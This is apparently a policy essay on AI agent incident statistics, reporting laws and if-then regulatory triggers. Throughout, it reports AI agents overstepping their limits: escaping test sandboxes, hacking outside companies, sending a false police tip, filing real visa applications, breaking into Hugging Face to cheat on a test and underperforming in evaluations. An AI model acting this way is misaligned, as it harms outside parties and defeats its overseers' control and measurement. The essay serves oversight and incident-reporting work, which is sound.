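Most of the records that might narrow that gap are lists of incidents, and a list can't show how risky AI agents are without a measure of how much people use them. The 188 cases of damage that Cyera counted would be alarming if people had run agents 10,000 times, but reassuring if they had run them 10 billion times. Aviation regulators divide accidents by flights or hours in the air. Nobody collects a comparable total for agents, so people argue about counts as if they were rates.

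### How an incident gets onto the record

An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it and then discloses it. The expected number of recorded incidents is therefore

exposure × incidents per task × share noticed × share disclosed.

A change in any of the four changes the count, as in this made-up example:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks run | 100 million | 1 billion |
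| Incidents per million tasks | 10 | 5 |
| Incidents that happen | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that somebody notices | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those disclosed | 25% | 50% |
| Incidents on record | 50 | 1,000 |

The record grows twentyfold although each task has become half as risky. The number of incidents does grow, but only fivefold.

The share of incidents that victims notice can be low, even for break-ins. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had attacked during tests, the first two it reached hadn't detected anything. On 18 July, an Anthropic model that had been told to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, when they found it in their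 records, marked as spam.

Both cases came to light because a developer had kept transcripts and searched them. Usually nobody does this for a copy of OpenClaw on a home computer. Even a developer's search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first one did. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, so the result depends partly on how well Claude judges Claude's behavior. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, lawmakers asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs of the tests.

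Deletions are probably also overrepresented among known accidents, because they are much easier to notice than some other failures. People will notice a missing database by the next morning but may never discover that a password was copied.

Disclosure depends mostly on the companies. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, for which it later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. In September OpenAI published six reports of worrying model behaviour along with its new voluntary disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting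 model misalignment*. That is an improvement, but a company that searches hard for such behaviour and publishes what it finds will look more dangerous than one that does neither.

Publicity also affects when incidents are reported. Anthropic began searching its old tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and its incident from January became public in September. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a surge in the second half of 2026 even if agents had behaved the same way all year.

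### Two public databases

The AI Incident Database gives each incident an ID number, a summary and a count of published reports. It lists 34 reports on a Chinese state-linked group's use of Claude Code for espionage in 2025, and three on an April 2026 test in which a Claude model broke out of a sandbox, as instructed, and then posted details of its method on public websites. The number of reports measures press interest, which probably also affects whether an event gets an entry at all.

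The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that groups news stories into events. The monitor classes an event as an "incident" if harm has occurred and as a "hazard" if harm is plausible, and it has a third class for background information. *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (OECD, 2026) treats the June action against Fable 5 as more than background because the government acted on a security concern. An official order can therefore add to the record of hazards even if, as Anthropic argued, the fault behind it was minor.

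The totals from the AI Incident Database and the OECD aren't comparable. The AI Incident Database counts the April test as an incident, although Anthropic said the model hadn't reached its own weights or the company's internal systems. The test would probably be a hazard under the OECD's definitions. The OECD's approach is better for separating harm from the possibility of harm, while the AI Incident Database is more convenient for following one case through many reports. Both cover AI in general, so a researcher has to pick out the cases involving agents. Neither records how much agents are used, which a researcher would need to know to calculate an incident rate.

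### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic's July review of its hacking tests is unusual because it reported the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 21 per million. If the runs were independent, the number of incidents would roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. Three incidents would then be consistent, at the 95% level, with any expected number between 0.62 and 8.77. That is a range of roughly 4 to 62 incidents per million runs, and the top is about 14 times the bottom.

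But the runs weren't independent. All three incidents depended on the same supplier's misconfigured test environments, and four runs attacked the same company because its name matched a fictional target's. The supplier could probably have prevented every incident by closing the connection, and the same mistake in more tests might have caused dozens. The data therefore contain roughly one observation of the most important event, the supplier's misconfiguration.

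When runs come in groups of m and the correlation between runs in a group is ρ, a rough correction multiplies the variance of an estimate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the groups held 1,000 runs each and the correlation were only 0.01, the factor would be about 11, and the 141,006 runs would carry as much information as roughly 13,000 independent ones. Anthropic's July post doesn't give the real groups or correlation, so nobody outside the company can make the correction properly.

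The rate also depends heavily on what goes into the fraction:

| Count | Divided by | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three incidents, July | 141,006 test runs | 21 |
| The six runs in which they happened | 141,006 test runs | 43 |
| Anthropic's four incidents, September | 481 million transcripts | 0.008 |
| AISI's runs with unsanctioned actions | 122 test runs | 82,000 |

All four figures are arithmetically correct. The 481 million transcripts include many in which the model had no opportunity to attack anyone, whereas AISI gave its agents an open internet connection. The most useful denominator for Anthropic would be the number of runs in which the connection was actually open, but the July post doesn't include that number either.

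AISI's average also hides a large difference between models. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the five other models in none of their 44. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used.

None of these rates applies directly to agents in ordinary use. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect released versions, and their task was to break into something. The runs were also much longer than ordinary tasks. The seven in Anthropic's incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The rate for an agent that handles refunds, for example, is probably far lower. But a deployed agent can meet situations that testers didn't anticipate, so the test rate isn't a reliable upper limit.

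Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a "weakest-link" rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. For example, complete records of how hard a robot's gripper pressed can't support a claim about safe contact if the calibration file is missing. In Anthropic's case, the weakest piece is the evidence that behaviour in a hacking test resembles behaviour elsewhere, and running another million hacking tests would not strengthen it.

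### No catastrophe in ten million tasks

Defenders of free deployment can point out that no agent in ordinary use has caused a catastrophe. How reassuring this is depends on how many tasks agents have performed, a number from which the rule of three gives an estimated upper limit on the risk of catastrophe per task.

If each task has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of completing n tasks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n tasks without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. For ten million tasks, that limit is about 3 in 10 million. If agents perform a billion tasks a year, a rate at that limit would mean about 300 catastrophes a year.

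The figure of 300 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Lowering the limit to one a year would take three billion tasks without an incident, or three years of use at a billion tasks a year, and developers would have replaced the models several times by then.

One catastrophe in the ten million tasks would raise the limit only from 300 a year to about 470. It would surely affect public opinion much more. The public's reaction would be partly justified, because a single case would show that the catastrophe can happen, and investigators could learn how it happened.

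The rule also assumes that the tasks are alike. Ten million refund claims provide almost no evidence about an agent that controls a power grid. And if all the tasks used the same model in the same month, the model might have a fault that nothing triggered that month.

A tested limit on an agent's permissions is usually much better evidence that the agent won't cause a rare disaster than a clean record is. An agent with no connection to the power grid can't switch it off, however few tasks it has completed.

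### What near misses add

Because catastrophes are too rare to count, safety engineers also study near misses. The voluntary guidance that US agencies published in October applies this approach to AI agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and that undermines its operator's limits, even if the action affects no outsider. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Misbehavior caused mainly by an attacker's prompt injection doesn't count as a control incident, because somebody was directing the agent.

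Near misses allow much more precise estimates. With three incidents, the 95% interval runs from about a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times it. With 300 near misses, it runs about 12% either side of the observed rate, again assuming the events are independent. A company that added a safeguard could tell fairly soon whether near misses had halved.

They also show what prevented the harm. At AISI, general security monitoring detected an agent because it used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitor watching the test itself, so an agent that generated less suspicious traffic might have carried on for longer.

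But near misses can be a misleading measure of risk. Their number may rise because a new safeguard stops agents just before they do damage, turning incidents into near misses, or because staff have become more willing to report them. Common near misses can also have different causes from the disaster people fear. Before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery, managers had been reassured by a low rate of personal injuries, which was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

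It is also hard to tell how close some incidents came to causing harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The model clearly exceeded its limits, but the government processed none of the applications. The episode is good evidence that the model works around obstacles, but it gives very little reason to think the model could obtain a visa.

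### Who must report what

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out of a test, according to Fischer and Presta. The main legal duties come from three states and the European Union and apply to developers of the most powerful models.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
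| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both from early 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The state laws would miss most of what happened in 2026. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), explains that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face breach would meet the last requirement. California officials later said the breach fell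 below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

Arnold and Llerena's best objection is that a company may have to investigate an event before it can tell whether it must report it, although the purpose of reporting is to get that information to the government. The reports also contain little detail. In California, a developer has to give only the date, a brief summary, the legal ground for reporting and whether the model was in internal use. LawAI recommends that developers report events anyone can recognise, such as a model attacking an outside system on its own, even if no harm results. It would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which seems right, because a company could otherwise avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

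In the EU, the deadlines come from a code of practice that developers can choose to sign. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

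The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report should include any related near misses that the developer found through monitoring.

The five-day deadline has the weakest legal basis. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm to property, but LawAI notes that "property" appears to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

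The Act also exempts research, testing and development on models that aren't yet on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear whether it still applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be sealed. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". The Act applied more clearly to the Hugging Face incident because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July. An incident involving only unreleased models might go unreported.

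None of these duties would have covered the deletion of PocketOS's database. The EU has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, as Freshfields explains, but an ordinary coding agent isn't one. Better reporting by the largest developers would therefore add little to what is known about everyday accidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting that also covers smaller and open models in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They note that people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

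Fear of lawsuits may make reports less candid, so GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours for early reporting, along with independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. Legislators could also ask how many runs or hours of operation each report covers. Developers usually have that number already, and without it the government could not calculate how often incidents occur, even with a better list of them.

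### Frequency, severity, cause and trend

Early incident data is strongest as evidence of what causes failures. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen and how. The PocketOS deletion, for example, proved that Railway's undo window had a gap. Detailed cases can't show how common each cause is, because companies choose which failures to investigate and publish.

The worst known incident shows only that harm can be at least that bad. If one incident in every 1,000 were a disaster, a random sample of 188 incidents, the number in Cyera's count, would have an 83% chance of containing none. The worst possible incident may therefore be far more severe than any on record. Small failures are also underreported, so the typical incident is probably milder than the recorded ones.

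The number of known incidents has risen, but this doesn't show that agents have become more dangerous per task, because people now use agents more and search more for incidents. Repeating the same test on successive models gives better evidence of a trend. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, newer models misbehaved less often, but they also recognised that it was a simulation. The evidence of a trend is stronger for AI-assisted attacks, which rose in the autumn, though the size of the rise is unknown.

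The incident data are weakest on how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, and no defensible figure exists. Anthropic's study of tool calls did not measure harm, and lists of accidents do not record how much agents were used. A provider could estimate the rate by choosing 10,000 tasks at random and asking the customers what went wrong. If 20 tasks had caused a real loss, the rate would be 0.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.12% to 0.31%. That estimate would be far better than anything now available on ordinary accidents, but a sample of 10,000 tasks would reveal almost nothing about catastrophes.

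## Choosing an intervention to fit the evidence

Even if a government commissioned that sample of 10,000 tasks now, it would have to decide what to do about AI agents before the results arrived. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The description is accurate, but it doesn't help much with the choice, and the report deliberately recommends no policy. The description also makes the choice look starker than it is, because "acting" can mean anything from shutting down every agent to asking companies to keep logs, which would do little damage if it turned out to be a mistake.

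### How much evidence to demand

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that the risks behind any "highly committal" policy "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They also called for testing, monitoring and incident reporting to produce more evidence. A high standard is sensible for expensive rules that are hard to repeal, such as a licensing scheme. But their argument leaves open how high the standard should be, and companies hold much of the evidence needed to meet it.

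Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that a high standard of evidence favours inaction because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure. A technology can also look safe until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was lost in 1986, and that record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by demanding more proof.

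Their solution separates substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering powerful models, reporting on their use after release and protecting whistleblowers. Another is to let courts compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors'. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined in February 2025 had such a rule. It could be quite powerful, because a developer that hadn't tested its stop commands would have to explain why not if its rivals had tested theirs.

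The tobacco comparison is the weaker part of Casper and colleagues' case. It shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that any particular demand is an abuse. They also complain that the 2024 article didn't disclose five authors' ties to companies that regulation might affect, though the article later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. Such ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it.

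It is better to judge a rule for agents by the burden it would impose if it turned out to be unnecessary than by whether it governs substance or process. A 48-hour delay on deletions is substantive because it limits what an agent can do, yet it imposes almost no burden. Registration is a process rule, but it becomes a licence if an agency can refuse an application.

No single standard of proof suits every rule, because rules differ in what they cost and how much harm they would prevent. Suppose a rule costs C a year and would prevent a share e of a harm of size H. The rule is worth having if the yearly chance of the harm is above C / (e × H). For a harm of £100 million, a deletion delay that costs £1 million and prevents half the harm needs a chance above 2%. A halt that costs £40 million and prevents 80% of the harm needs a chance above 50%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should want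 the delay and oppose the halt. If the harm were £10 billion, the halt would need a chance of only 0.5%, so weak evidence of a very large harm can justify an expensive rule. The calculation leaves out harms that can't be measured in money, and people will disagree about all the inputs.

Both sides want more evidence in the meantime. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, likewise calls on policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for the leading developers.

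### Five questions to ask of a harm

The cost of a rule is only half of the choice. The other half is whether the rule fits the harm, which depends on five things:

- How severe is the harm, and can anyone reverse it?
- What caused it?
- Who could have prevented it most easily?
- How fast does it spread?
- Would delay teach anybody anything useful?

Liability may be sufficient if money can make up for the harm and the person responsible can pay. Otherwise, somebody has to act before the harm occurs.

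The cause of a failure determines what to change. If a permission check was missing, the fix is to add one, but an agent that can hack past such checks may have to stay out of use. One well-documented case is often enough to establish the cause.

A rule should normally bind whoever can prevent the harm most easily, and that is often not the user. Railway, for example, could protect all its customers with one change.

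The speed of a harm matters because people and agencies need time to respond. A regulator can take several months to deal with a biased shopping agent, but protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds has to be in place beforehand.

Waiting helps only if tests or other people's experience would reveal an agent's faults. If a fault would appear only in use, a small, contained trial usually makes more sense than a halt.

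### Which instrument would have prevented what

The table applies these questions to four harms from 2026. A dagger marks an entry that a reasonable person could dispute.

| Harm | Deployment pause | Prior approval | Operating standards | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted production database | Only if it covered ordinary coding agents | Probably not† | Yes | Perhaps† |
| Exposed personal agents | On work computers at most | Probably not | Probably† | No |
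| Attackers running open-weight agents | No, once the weights are public | Only if it came before publication† | In most cases, if they cover the victims' own security | No |
| Escape during testing | No | Only if it covered the tests themselves† | Probably† | Perhaps† |

An operating standard would have saved PocketOS's database. Either a token limited to web addresses or a delay on every deletion would have been enough, and both were cheap. A pause that covered coding agents would also have worked, but it would have stopped all their useful work to prevent a loss that a delay could have prevented. Prior approval might have worked if the inspector had tested Railway's deletion requests, but testing only the model would have missed the gap. The liability entry is open to dispute because Railway already risked losing customers or a lawsuit over such a gap and still left it open. Defenders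 of liability can answer that no court had yet made a host pay for an agent's deletion, and that one clear ruling would have changed every host's behaviour.

For people whose OpenClaw agents exposed their messages and passwords, the best remedy was probably a safe default, under which the control panel refuses connections from the internet unless the owner deliberately allows them. The software's maker could do this once for everyone. This choice is disputable because owners can change the setting, and because a government may struggle to enforce a standard against developers of free software. Liability would have done little, because the careless person was usually also the victim.

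Criminals who run open-weight agents will not ask for approval or keep logs, so the useful standards here are those that bind hospitals, councils and companies. These organisations could prevent nearly all the attacks the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen by following ordinary security practice, which is hardly a matter of agent policy. An approval scheme for publishing weights might have kept some models from attackers, but a reviewer might well have approved the models they used, because the tools gave attackers no new abilities.

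A pause on deployment would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that no law governs the security of AI systems that companies run internally, so no existing rule covered the test's conditions either. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that the test environment was never sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems. A standard requiring physical disconnection for the most dangerous tests would probably have worked, since staff could copy the necessary software onto the machines beforehand. An OpenAI employee was more pessimistic, saying that nobody can patch "every single thing that a creative AI can do". That is a good reason not to rely on patches, but a much weaker argument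 against removing the connection.

Operating standards do best in every row of the table, although they bind a different party each time: a host, a software maker, the victims and a developer. But the table is biased in their favour because it includes only harms that have already happened, none of which was a catastrophe. A pause is meant to prevent harms too severe to let happen even once.

### Sandboxes and testbeds

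Some policies aim to improve the evidence before a government commits to an approach. Partnership on AI favours sandboxes and testbeds, and lists 12 main research questions about agents and 45 narrower ones that these could help to answer.

Testbeds and regulatory sandboxes produce different evidence. A testbed is equipment for repeating experiments on one kind of system, such as a copy of a hospital's network. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial, sometimes with real customers. Singh and colleagues point out that results from a testbed may not hold for other hardware, software or workloads. A regulator can learn a good deal about the company and the product from a sandbox, but a sandbox alone can't establish that the technology is safe.

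A bank might, for instance, let an agent pay bills for 500 customers for six months, with a limit of £200 per payment. The regulator would receive the logs and could stop the trial. By the end, the regulator would know how often customers disputed a payment and whether the limit had held, but not what would happen with five million customers.

Singh and colleagues warn about two recurring failures: people treat a limited experiment as a guarantee about deployment, or an attack corrupts the experiment itself. OpenAI's agents attempted something like the second when they broke into Hugging Face to cheat on their test. A sandbox therefore needs to keep its scores and records where the agent can't reach them.

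Trial results also need to be kept in a form that others can use. In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) observe that early trials of AI are often informal and vary between teams, which makes the results hard to compare. They built a prototype in Finland that stores approval decisions and audit logs as part of the evidence from each experiment. They drew its requirements from interviews with three companies, so the prototype shows that such a system is feasible, but not that it leads to better decisions.

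The main danger is that research becomes a substitute for deciding. A list of 57 questions will never be finished, and new agents will raise more. A sandbox is more useful when the regulator has said in advance how it will respond to each possible result.

### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well later. It assumes that AI as significant as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what abilities, benefits and risks it will bring. It also assumes that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists to start.

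The measures Winter and Bullock suggest include reports to government, audits, whistleblower protection, better security at AI companies and much more money for hiring experts. They consider the burden on companies small. Under a reporting rule that was proposed by the Biden administration and abandoned after a change of president, about five companies would each have sent roughly one email every few months. The plan is "radical" because of its spending. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a measure, because they think a 5% chance of improving such a large transition is worth far more than the money.

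That argument is persuasive for hiring and testing, but it could justify almost any expense, and experts hired for one project aren't available for another. The plan also barely covers ordinary accidents. A government doesn't need to keep its options open about deletion delays, since the evidence for them is already good enough.

Winter and Bullock answer several objections, including that officials with new powers will look for excuses to use them. They reply that most of their measures provide information and staff, not power over products, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. For the same reason, they leave out wider emergency powers, which a government could use against its political enemies.

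That omission looks less safe since the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5, two months after the essay appeared. A government without a suitable emergency power may stretch a power meant for other purposes, so a narrow emergency power with published conditions might protect companies better than none.

Governments are supposed to regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but people looking at the same incidents disagree about whether it is already clear, so someone has to specify in advance what would make it clear.

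### Triggers fixed in advance

To fit an intervention to the evidence, Winter and Bullock recommend if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated event occurs. Such rules can win support from people who disagree about the risk, because someone who thinks agents are safe expects the event never to happen and so gives up little by agreeing to the rule.

AI companies have written many commitments of this kind, with mixed results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company's promise to delay deployment "until risks are mitigated", with no exact threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models released in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a demanding hacking test in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" risk under its own policy and added safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos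 Preview completed the test in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so the result triggered nothing under it. Ten attempts is a small sample. A company can be careful without a threshold, but outsiders then can't tell beforehand what it will do.

Thresholds also go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and advises policymakers to plan for replacing the measure as well as changing the number, which a fixed review date would force them to do.

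### A sample trigger

A trigger for coding agents might look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

- **Scope:** a commercial agent that can delete live data without a person's approval.
- **Threshold:** 12 confirmed unauthorised deletions in a month, for an agent that performs five million tasks a month in which it could delete something.
- **Response:** within 24 hours, the company makes the agent ask a person before every deletion. Its other work continues.
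- **Release:** an outside tester tries to make the agent delete protected data by every available route, and the system blocks each attempt. The regulator must rule within 14 days, or the restriction ends.
- **Review:** after six months and then every year. The trigger expires after three years unless the legislature renews it.

This would not have saved PocketOS, because its database would have been one of the twelve. It is meant to catch faults that ordinary standards miss. The words "every available route" are there because Railway's delay had a gap.

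If one unauthorised deletion per million tasks is tolerable, an agent with exactly that rate would cause five a month on average. If the deletions were independent, chance alone would produce 12 or more, and set off the trigger by mistake, in about 0.5% of months, or roughly once in 15 years. With 20 such agents on the market, there would be more than one false alarm a year.

Raising the threshold to 15 would almost eliminate false alarms, but if an agent became four times as dangerous, the chance of catching it in the first month would be 90%, compared with 98% for a threshold of 12. The lower threshold is better here because a false alarm only means that people have to approve deletions for a couple of weeks. The higher threshold would be easier to defend if the response were a complete shutdown.

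### Companies that hide incidents

An agent's maker can defeat the trigger much more easily by concealing incidents. The agent that has become four times as dangerous now causes 20 unauthorised deletions a month. If its maker reports only half of them, the chance of setting off the trigger falls from 98% to 30%. If the maker reports a quarter, the agent's record looks like that of a tolerable agent. The maker could also inflate the number of tasks by splitting jobs into smaller pieces.

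The regulator should collect reports from hosts and customers as well as from the company, and audit a random sample of the company's records. The penalty for hiding incidents, multiplied by the chance of being caught, also has to exceed the cost of admitting them. If the restriction would cost the company £10 million and an audit has a 20% chance of exposing concealment, the penalty has to be above £50 million. Employees can also report concealment, but California's SB 53 gives its special whistleblower protection only to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. An engineer in another team who noticed missing reports might not qualify.

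A company that writes its own trigger can avoid it by changing it, without hiding anything. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI companies' safety policies. About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies' own accounts failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model did the initial coding and no second person checked it independently. Still, the findings are a good reason to put triggers in law and to require companies to list every change.

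Companies can influence a law too. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, says the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. In his account, reported by Booth, lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened the bill, and the final version did not require that disclosure.

### When the first incident is too large

A trigger set at 12 incidents is useless if a single incident could black out a country. For harms this large, the threshold has to be an event that precedes the harm. A law could, for example, require a developer to confine a model to physically isolated machines as soon as one of its agents escapes a test environment or keeps acting after a stop command. The developer could run the model elsewhere again once an outside inspector had confirmed that the escape route was closed and the stop command worked.

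This trigger would have gone off at OpenAI in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when staff noticed that an agent had reached the internet. It might also go off often. The OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and the day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, it revealed that it had shut down another internal system that had escaped its sandbox. Even if every alarm is real, a rule that stops work every few weeks gives staff a strong reason to call an escape something else, so the definition of an escape should depend on a fact that outsiders can check, such as a connection to an outside server.

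A threshold based on ability, like OpenAI's, can trigger an intervention before an agent has misbehaved. But the test may miss the ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models sometimes perform worse in evaluations than elsewhere. A missed ability matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

For a few systems, such as power grid controls, no warning sign is dependable enough, so the if-then rule should work in reverse. The agent stays out until a stated event occurs, such as a successful test of protective equipment that the agent can't override.
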